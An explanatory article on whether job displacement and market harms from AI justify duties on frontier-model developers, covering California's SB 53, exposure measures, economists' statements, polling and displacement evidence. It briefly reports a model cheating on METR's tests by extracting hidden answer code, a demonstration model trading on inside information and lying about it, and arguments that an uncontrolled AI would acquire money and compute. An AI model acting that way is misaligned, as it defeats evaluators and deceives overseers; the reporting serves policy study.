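# Labour and market disruption from AI in the case for overseeing frontier models

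## Frontier models, their oversight and two kinds of economic harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fit this definition. They top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Several governments now place duties on the companies that build such models. The usual reasons are that a model might help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Some people who want more oversight add two economic reasons: AI will put large numbers of people out of work, and it will help traders manipulate markets or set off a financial crisis. Whether these reasons belong in the case for overseeing frontier models is disputed, because rules on model developers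 might do little to prevent a harm even if it is real and large.

The term dates from a July 2023 white paper. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, recall that they and their co-authors coined it for models that were both highly capable and possibly dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It is now commonly used for highly capable models, mostly without regard to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months (*Our mission*), so a model stays at the frontier roughly until a better one has been on the market for a year.

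Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, so they mostly use the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Training compute is a rough proxy, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The legal definition can therefore exclude models that are at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

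As of December 2026, these models do much of their work as AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### What oversight of a developer consists of

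Frontier model oversight means duties or controls on the developer of a frontier model. The main tools are testing before release, published safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and limits on release.

Evaluators test a model before release to find out what it can do and how it behaves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a second version that it called "railfree", and access to the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR set it software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model cheated often enough that its final score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's write-up, which limits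 how independent such a test can be.

A safety framework describes which capabilities a developer would consider dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow one. The framework must address catastrophic risk. AGORA's text of the law defines this as a risk that a frontier model contributes, through conduct the law lists, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

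California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned against confusing incident reporting, which informs an authority of what happened, with information sharing, which alerts other developers to a threat, and incident response, which contains the damage.

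In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what its framework promises, which examines the company more than the model. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement. Some outside review happens by invitation. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the published version, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

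Release limits are the strongest of these tools. Anderljung and Korinek describe a range from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release until the risks have fallen. For the riskiest systems they suggest a "safety case", in which the company must persuade a regulator that the model is safe enough before releasing it, much as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers do with their products.

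### Rules on developers and rules on users

Other rules apply to the people and firms that use AI. An employer who dismisses staff must follow employment law whether the work goes to a subcontractor or to software. A trader who deceives the market breaks securities law whether or not they use a model, and a bank answers to its supervisor for the technology it relies on. These rules govern what people and firms do, and mostly apply regardless of how much computing went into the tool.

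Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, makes the same distinction for discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. She wants frontier laws to cover only exceptional risks, and laws on how AI is used to cover these harms, so that the frontier category does not become a catch-all. Her examples do not include jobs or markets, but her argument also applies to them.

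Anderljung and Korinek want rules on both the development and the use of AI. They grant that rules on use deal with many problems, since they act close to the harm and many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. They compare this to aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies and other rules govern who may pilot it, how the airline maintains it and how passengers behave. They argue for also regulating developers because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, users find ways around the safeguards, and capabilities spread quickly once a model is out, after which nobody can withdraw them.

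These are good reasons for acting early against a harm that is sudden and hard to reverse, such as the release of a pathogen. It is less clear that they apply to a redundancy, which an identifiable employer decides on and which usually leaves a written record. A market crash is an intermediate case, because it can happen in minutes but exchanges and supervisors already have powers to deal with it. Anderljung and Korinek mention protecting workers only in passing, in a list of further efforts that governments will need to make.

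### Tasks, jobs and the labour share

A job consists of many tasks. A claims clerk at an insurer, for example, reads forms, compares them with the policy, phones customers, identifies suspicious claims and explains to a manager why they are suspicious. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a clerk has ten tasks and AI could do or speed up six of them, exposure is 60%, counting each task equally. Exposure does not measure job losses, because the insurer might cut six clerks in ten, keep them all and settle claims faster, or lower its prices and end up hiring more.

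Measures of AI ability can be misread in the same way. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent has a given chance (often 50%) of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a full day's work in every job. The humans used for comparison are like new hires or freelancers, who lack an established employee's background knowledge. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score.

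Results from real workplaces are uneven in the same way, and an agent can do much of a person's work without being able to do the whole job. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October, up from 13% in March. In a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the group sets for its employees.

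Displacement occurs when a person loses a job, or is not offered one, because AI does the work. A law firm that stops recruiting trainees because AI does their work displaces people without dismissing anyone, so lay-off figures will not include them.

For that reason researchers often compare groups of workers. The kept-pace gap is the percentage by which a group's employment falls short of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as a comparison group's. Suppose employment among young programmers falls from 100 to 95 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 110. If the programmers had kept pace, their employment would be 110, so the gap is 15 out of 110, or about 14%, even though their employment fell by only 5%. If their employment had stayed at 100, the gap would still be about 9%. The gap alone does not show that AI caused the difference.

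The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. It can fall while everyone keeps their job. If national income is 100 and workers receive 60, and AI then raises income to 120 and pay to 66, workers are better off, but their share has fallen from 60% to 55% and the owners of capital have taken most of the gain. Concern about a falling labour share is about distribution, and the remedies for that are mostly different from the remedies for unemployment.

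### Manipulation and financial systemic risk

Market manipulation is conduct meant to mislead other traders about price, supply or demand. In spoofing, one form of it, a trader places large orders to buy a share, intending to cancel them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the orders. Because the definition depends on intent, it is hard to apply when an AI agent places the orders and no human told it to deceive anybody.

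Algorithmic collusion is a different problem, in which pricing or trading programs sustain profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between their owners. Two sellers' programs might each learn that a price cut only leads the other to cut too, so both keep prices high and customers pay more, even though nobody has sent a false signal.

Financial systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and impairs the financial system. Suppose many funds rely on the same model, and its output leads them all to sell the same bonds on the same morning. The price drops, and other holders who bought with borrowed money have to sell too. The banks that lent to them take losses and stop lending. This can happen even if everyone acts honestly. Conversely, a fraudster can manipulate the share price of one tiny company and ruin a few hundred buyers without affecting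 the financial system.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from a highly capable general-purpose model. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would pose a systemic risk under the Act even if the financial system were unaffected. The Act's code of practice narrows the term, as Maldonado notes, to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". Here, manipulation is of people's beliefs and behaviour, and would affect share prices only incidentally. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by independent experts, uses "systemic risk" in another way. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the labour market as the example. The claim that AI poses systemic risks is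 therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

### Four questions, and a call centre

Anyone who offers an economic harm as a reason to oversee frontier models owes an answer to four questions:

1. How does the harm arise?
2. What evidence is there for it?
3. Does it depend on frontier capability?
4. Is acting on the developer the best remedy?

The second question needs a time limit, because almost any harm is possible eventually. Here, the near term runs to the end of 2028. Within that period, harms already observed are distinct from those forecast, however good the model behind the forecast.

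A hypothetical firm has 200 call-centre workers, who mostly tell customers where their parcels are and change delivery dates. The firm replaces them with a model that anyone can download and that is well behind the frontier.

The harm arises from the employer's decision. Two hundred people lose their wages, and some of them will struggle to find work that pays as well. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused the model. The workers lose their jobs because the model answers the phone competently, and it would pass a safety test that looks for dangerous behaviour.

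The firm's payroll records the jobs, so the evidence is about as strong as it can be. But if customers were already switching to an app, some of those jobs would have gone anyway, and AI would have displaced fewer than 200 workers. The episode is also weak evidence about national employment, which depends on where the 200 workers go next and on what the firm and its customers do with the money saved.

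Frontier capability played no part in the call centre's closure. Had a regulator blocked every frontier model that year, the firm would have gone ahead with the model it had. Strict limits at the frontier a few years earlier might have delayed the closure, because today's cheap models match the frontier models of that time. Anderljung and Korinek point out that an open-source model of similar ability to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, appeared about two years after it. But such limits would also have delayed everything else the model was good for, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

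The developer is also the wrong party to target, because it may not know that the employer exists. The employer knows exactly who will lose their job and when, so a notice period or severance pay reaches those people directly. Unemployment insurance reaches them whatever caused the job loss. The harm is real and the evidence for it is good, but it is not a reason to oversee frontier models.

If the calls were instead disputes over insurance claims, which only the newest models can handle, the answer to the third question would change, because without a frontier model the jobs would have stayed for the time being. The answer to the fourth would hardly change, since notice and severance pay would still do more for the staff than any test of the model. But the developer could provide warning. It may learn before any employer does that its new model can settle a dispute, and a law could require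 it to publish that.

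## How economic harm is used to argue for overseeing frontier models

People who cite economic harm in the case for overseeing frontier models usually worry that AI could reduce the demand for human work across a whole economy, that it could do so faster than governments can respond, that people would lose political power along with their wages, or that an AI system outside human control could use money to get what it needs. Campaigners often treat these worries as one, but the worries rest on different premises, and not all of them support imposing duties on developers.

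### How jobs entered the official debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories gave job automation as one reason to halt training of these frontier models, asking, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" They also wanted well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

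In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden dealt with labour disruption separately from the oversight of frontier models. The order required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defined the models of concern as posing a serious risk to security, "national economic security" or public health and safety. Its three examples were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, though the definition sounds broad enough to include unemployment. In a separate part of the order, Biden told his economic advisers to study AI's effect on the labour market and the Department of Labor to review how well agencies could support displaced workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

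Two days after Biden signed, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In their declaration, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 quotes, they said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They had misuse, control and cybersecurity in mind, and listed human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns. The declaration mentions employment only as one of the areas where people already used AI.

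The summit also led to the Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped produce. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but kept labour market disruption. They class it as a systemic risk, meaning one that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. By that definition, a risk can be systemic even if no model malfunctions or is misused.

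Their claims about labour are cautious. They cite one study's estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to AI. Research from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025.

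Economists disagree about how AI will affect work. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect much lower wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. According to the report, much of the dispute is over whether AI will reach that level and whether new kinds of work for people will appear. The report is therefore evidence that experts count labour disruption among the risks of frontier AI, but not that they expect mass unemployment. Nor does it show that they want regulators to test models for it, since the report makes no policy recommendations.

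### Job loss as a severe harm

The simplest argument compares job loss with the harms that oversight already covers:

1. Losing work does people serious harm.
2. AI could take work from a large part of the population.
3. Governments should oversee the source of any harm on that scale.
4. So governments should oversee frontier developers because of job loss, as well as because of weapons and cyberattacks.

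At a webinar a week after the November midterms, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, warned that the government was doing too little to prepare for widespread changes to employment (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He called for comprehensive federal oversight, including a dedicated agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment.

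How much work AI could take is uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. But of 16 leading economists the Wall Street Journal surveyed in June 2026, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Even if the losses turn out to be large, their size alone does little to settle the case for oversight, because a lost job is easier to compensate for than a death from a pathogen. If 20,000 people each lose $50,000 in wages, the total is $1 billion, the amount at which SB 53 treats property loss from a single incident as catastrophic. An ordinary recession costs far more. But a government can replace at least part of a lost wage afterwards, and rich countries already have offices that do this.

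*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of the argument in which capable, widely used AI displaces people from paid work, and people die because they can't afford what they need to survive. The paper treats this as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. Its proposed remedy is mostly "downstream", in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This gives a model's developer a fairly small part, even in the catastrophic version of the argument.

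Critics of a new remit add that labour and financial regulators already exist. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel as Penniman, thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Job losses seem much closer to the specific harms than to existential risk. Persily suggested testing before deployment and incident reporting as additional safeguards.

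A decent reply is that existing rules may make the problem worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. An employer who replaces a clerk with software avoids nearly all of them. That gives a government good grounds to change its tax and labour law, but much weaker grounds to ask a safety institute to examine the software.

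### Speed, and "We Must Act Now"

The economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the white paper that introduced the term "frontier model", makes a different argument, based on the speed of change. Steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, he says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), but AI may give them only a few years. Laws, training systems and welfare programmes take time to build, and if AI changes the economy before they are ready, a government that waits for certainty will act too late. He therefore argues that governments should start building them before the evidence is complete.

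Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said this when launching a statement he organised with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham in July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Nearly 2,000 people had signed by the time Axios published *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, which includes the statement's full text. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

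The text they signed is three short paragraphs long and claims less than Korinek does. It says that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job displacement among the possible risks. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

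The statement does not mention frontier models, safety tests or audits. A tax on automation or a research grant would count as an incentive. The ten-year horizon also runs well past the end of 2028. As Axios observed, the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the statement vague. It supports the claim that economists want governments to prepare, but citing it for frontier model oversight requires a further premise that duties on developers are the way to gain time or information.

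John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. His objection reflects a worry that acting early against unknown risks could block very large gains in living standards. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who signed, replied that AI already has a direction. He sees the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and thinks steering should come first.

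Cochrane's objection is stronger for jobs than for weapons. When a developer stops a model from helping to make a nerve agent, the public loses almost nothing. But the Safety Report notes that labour market risks and productivity gains often come from the same uses of AI. A model that settles insurance claims in seconds saves customers money for the same reason that it threatens clerks' jobs, so a regulator could not block one effect and keep the other. The history of the steam engine does not settle the question, because Penniman also appealed to the Industrial Revolution, as a case in which disrupted work and concentrated wealth fed decades of political conflict. Both men have a point, since earlier waves of automation caused displaced workers significant hardship but raised many workers' real wages in the longer run.

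In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise about speed by separating progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Firms have to redesign their work around a new tool before it changes much, and they can do that only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rebuild them around it. If AI follows the same course, institutions will have more time than Korinek thinks, however fast the models improve.

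The figures on adoption give each side something. Americans took up general-purpose AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer or the internet, and the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Yet reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Opening a chatbot at work is also a long way from reorganising a claims department. Capability, at least, is moving at something like the speed Korinek describes. The Safety Report's writers judged that coding agents could reliably do some tasks of about half an hour, and within a year agents were often finishing day-long ones. ("Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the change is still large.)

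The argument from speed supports some action on developers. The Safety Report lists pacing deployment as one way to give workers time to adapt, and a developer is well placed to do that. According to the report, tests on realistic work tasks can give some indication of which occupations a new model will affect, but it is hard to predict whether a given system will replace workers, help them or create new work. Pacing is therefore an imprecise measure, while publishing test results early would do much less harm if the prediction proved wrong. Cunningham, who works at METR, compared the present situation to driving in fog, which supports getting better information at least as much as it supports slowing down.

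### Power without work

Kulveit and colleagues are less concerned with lost income than with lost influence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI takes over that work, states and firms depend on people less.
3. Institutions that no longer depend on people will tend to drift away from what people want, and votes, strikes and boycotts will do less to pull them back.
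4. Drift in one institution makes it worse in others, since firms that profit from AI can spend the profits on influencing laws and opinion.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their societies, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

The dependence in the opening premise is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A state that taxes wages has an interest in schools and health. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Some oil states depend less on their citizens because oil revenue leaves them needing little tax, and those citizens end up with less say in government.

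Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build their essay series *The intelligence curse* on the same comparison. Resource-rich states often neglect their citizens, and Drago and Laine expect powerful actors with labour-replacing AI to lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, raises concerns beyond inequality between rich and poor, about whether anyone with power would still have a reason to care about people in general and whether society could still change.

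Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that every feedback loop in the story makes the problem worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in real history people organise, fight back and change course. He still expects serious social conflict, some of it before the technology arrives, because people react to what they think is coming.

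Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist. They argue that resistance gets harder as economic power moves, because the firms replacing workers can also pay to shape policy. American voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance in November 2026, which looks like the opposition Jedlička has in mind. Those voters still have jobs, pay taxes and staff the police, and the theory is about what happens once they don't, so the votes can't settle whether it is right.

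This argument depends more on very capable AI than any other argument about jobs, because it applies only if machines can replace people at almost everything. The usual tools of oversight are also poorly suited to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. As with the call centre, a model could pass every safety test and still contribute to the harm. Drago and Laine want people to develop technology that keeps humans economically relevant. Who owns AI, who pays tax on it and who can vote on its use matter more here than what an evaluator finds before release.

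### Money as a means for an uncontrolled system

Another argument starts from loss of control. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would need computing power, accounts and perhaps people willing to run errands, all of which money can buy. Companies are also giving AI agents permission to spend money. If these premises hold, the ability to earn, move and hide money makes a loss of control more dangerous, and developers should test models for that ability before release.

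The Safety Report contains the parts of this argument but does not combine them into a case for economic oversight. It names three features of an AI system's environment that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it works with are, such as financial systems; its access to the outside world, such as an internet connection; and its permissions, which might let it start financial transactions or open accounts. The report also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well at tasks related to obtaining computing power, but unevenly at other steps an AI would need to copy itself. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o are now far behind the frontier.

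Banks have to check who their customers are, but the check confirms the identity of the person who opened the account, and an AI agent using that account doesn't need to pass it again. Bank checks are therefore a weaker reason than they seem for objecting that money adds little to the case for oversight. The other reason given is that the danger is loss of control, which oversight already covers. In a research demonstration, though, a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, which suggests that financial misconduct and deception of overseers can occur together.

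Of the four arguments, this one fits developer oversight best, because an evaluator can measure the ability in a model before release. It would justify adding financial tasks to tests for loss of control. Limits on permissions would mostly apply to the firms that deploy agents. None of this concerns unemployment, so a person could accept all of it and still expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

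### Whether a wider remit weakens the rest

Some people who accept that the economic harms are serious still want them left out of frontier oversight. Maldonado's warning against turning the frontier category into a catch-all applies here. Suppose a new agency has 100 evaluators and the legislature tells it to assess jobs as well as weapons. If 30 of them move to forecasting employment, 70 remain to check whether models can help with pathogens. The agency also gains new opponents, because every employer in the country has an interest in how it rules on jobs, many more than have an interest in how it tests for nerve agents.

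Penniman disagrees with going issue by issue. He thinks there is too little time for a gradual approach and that Congress should "go big". The Safety Report offers something of a middle position, since it narrowed its scope to the frontier but still covered labour. But a report can add a chapter on jobs without weakening its chapter on biological weapons if each has its own experts. An agency with a fixed budget and legal powers has to trade one issue off against the other, so the report's example only weakly supports a wide regulatory remit. Separate staff and money for labour research would meet much of this objection.

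### What voters want

Most Americans share the worry about jobs. AP-NORC, a polling centre, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation.

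Jobs are therefore about as strong a political concern as loss of control, and a bill that promised to address both could expect support in both parties. The poll does not show what the bill should contain, since people who want the government to protect workers might want severance pay, retraining or a ban on the next model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were starting, but he admitted at the *Newsweek* webinar that policymakers had no robust answers. He mentioned rules on AI-related lay-offs but conceded that it would be hard to tell which ones AI had caused.

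Worries about jobs don't measure the risk to them either. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in September, more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Both expectations could be right, but workers whose own jobs are getting easier are probably relying on news and general impressions when they predict what will happen to everyone else's. Those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Most respondents wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

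The midterm elections are harder to interpret. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests over data centres and similar developments, of which opponents won 40. Yet when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1%. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of respondents to an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can rate many issues as major and still put something else first, and in the exit poll from CBS News (2026) the economy ranked first, followed by the state of democracy.

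Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI and its industry in 13% and utility bills in 10%. The researchers did not report fear for jobs as a main reason, though it may lie behind some of the distrust. The survey therefore gives little support to Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and treated votes on data centres as votes about jobs when he said that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced.

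The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio alone, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The think tank accepts that local communities may turn data centres away but opposes a national ban, so it has a reason to play the results down, though its point about Ohio is fair. Mamo, from the other side of politics, also saw no national mandate in the results, because some places want the investment. But legislators of both parties have now seen that opposing the AI industry can win votes, and protecting workers is among the most popular reasons they can give for opposing it.

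## How to tell whether AI is already displacing workers

As of December 2026, researchers have not found AI causing job losses across a whole economy. In several countries they have found employers hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, and in the largest American payroll study the shortfall is growing. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and their estimates depend a good deal on which groups of workers they compare.

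### Lay-off announcements and national figures

The evidence most people see is a company announcing that it has cut jobs because of AI. Snap, Cisco and Block have all done so, according to HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40% of its staff. These statements are weak evidence because a company chooses which reason to give. One that hired too many people during the pandemic, or is losing customers, looks better to investors if it attributes the cuts to AI. The French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, concludes that some firms use AI as a cover for other reasons. Executives describe much smaller effects in surveys, where no share price is at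 stake. In a study the Atlanta Fed (2026) published in February, 78% of American firms were using AI, but executives reported that it had had little effect so far on employment or productivity.

Even an honest announcement is hard to interpret, because some of the jobs might have gone anyway, as with the call centre. The numbers are also small compared with ordinary turnover. Employers lay off or discharge well over a million Americans in a typical month, while Oracle's cuts, among the largest in the news, came to 21,000. Lay-off announcements also leave out jobs that were never offered. Gizmodo reports that, according to PwC's global chairman, AI led the firm to drop a plan to recruit 100,000 people. The same article cites an Irish government report which found that employers in Ireland had adjusted to AI mainly through changes in hiring.

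National statistics are more reliable, but they combine the effects of everything that happens in an economy. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of a sudden jump. AI could still be speeding up work in some offices while something else slows down the rest of the economy. A jump would not have proved much either, because output per hour also rises when firms buy better machinery or when the least efficient ones close. Even growth that plainly comes from AI may have little to do with how people work. *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from the French statistics office INSEE, traces AI's effect on the American economy since late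 2022 mainly to investment in hardware, software and data centres.

The labour share has the same weakness. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The more familiar figure of around 60% also counts part of what the self-employed earn. But the share had been drifting down for about two decades before ChatGPT appeared, and it falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, whatever the cause.

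The unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and looking for it. It leaves out a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring, and one who settles for a job in a café. The rate is more useful when researchers split it by occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, did this in March 2026 and found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, though 22- to 25-year-olds were starting jobs in them at a rate about 14% lower, according to jdp.manus.space's *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026). The Bank of Canada has found something similar among Canadian workers. Those in highly exposed occupations have faced a greater risk of unemployment since 2019 because people without a job find it harder to get one, while people in work have left or lost their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. This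 is harder to attribute to AI because it began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Measuring exposure

A displacement study starts by deciding which jobs AI could affect. Most American studies use scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had people and GPT-4 review the tasks that O*NET, a government database, lists for each occupation and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure, which economists call β, is roughly the average over its tasks. If four of an occupation's ten tasks score 1 and another four score 0.5, its β is 0.6.

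The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use AI. Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to the O*NET tasks and calculates the share that relates to each occupation. It also labels each conversation "automative" if the user hands the task over, for example by asking for a finished letter to a customer, or "augmentative" if the user works on it with Claude, perhaps by asking for comments on a draft.

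Both measures have gaps. Eloundou's scores are judgements about what the models of 2023 could do, and they don't show whether any employer uses AI for the work. Anthropic's index measures use, but only of one company's product. It classifies conversations rather than users, so a teenager who asks Claude to fix a computer game counts towards software development.

A more basic problem is that exposure comes close to measuring office work. French economists had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 rate 16,740 work skills by how well AI could perform them alone, then marked down skills that need experience or human contact. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* reports that accounting staff scored 99 out of 100 and childminders 1. American scores produce much the same ranking. Among the least exposed fifth of American occupations, none has a workforce with more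 than 35% college graduates, and only two are suitable for remote work. So anything else that has hurt offices, graduates or remote workers since 2022 will look like an effect of AI unless researchers find a way to separate its effects from AI's.

### Choosing a comparison group and data

Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by choosing suitable comparison groups. Comparing young accountants with young electricians controls for anything that affects all young people, such as a general slowdown in hiring, while comparing young accountants with older ones controls for anything that affects accountancy as a whole. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't comes closer to isolating AI's effect, but firms choose whether to use it, and those that do may already have been different.

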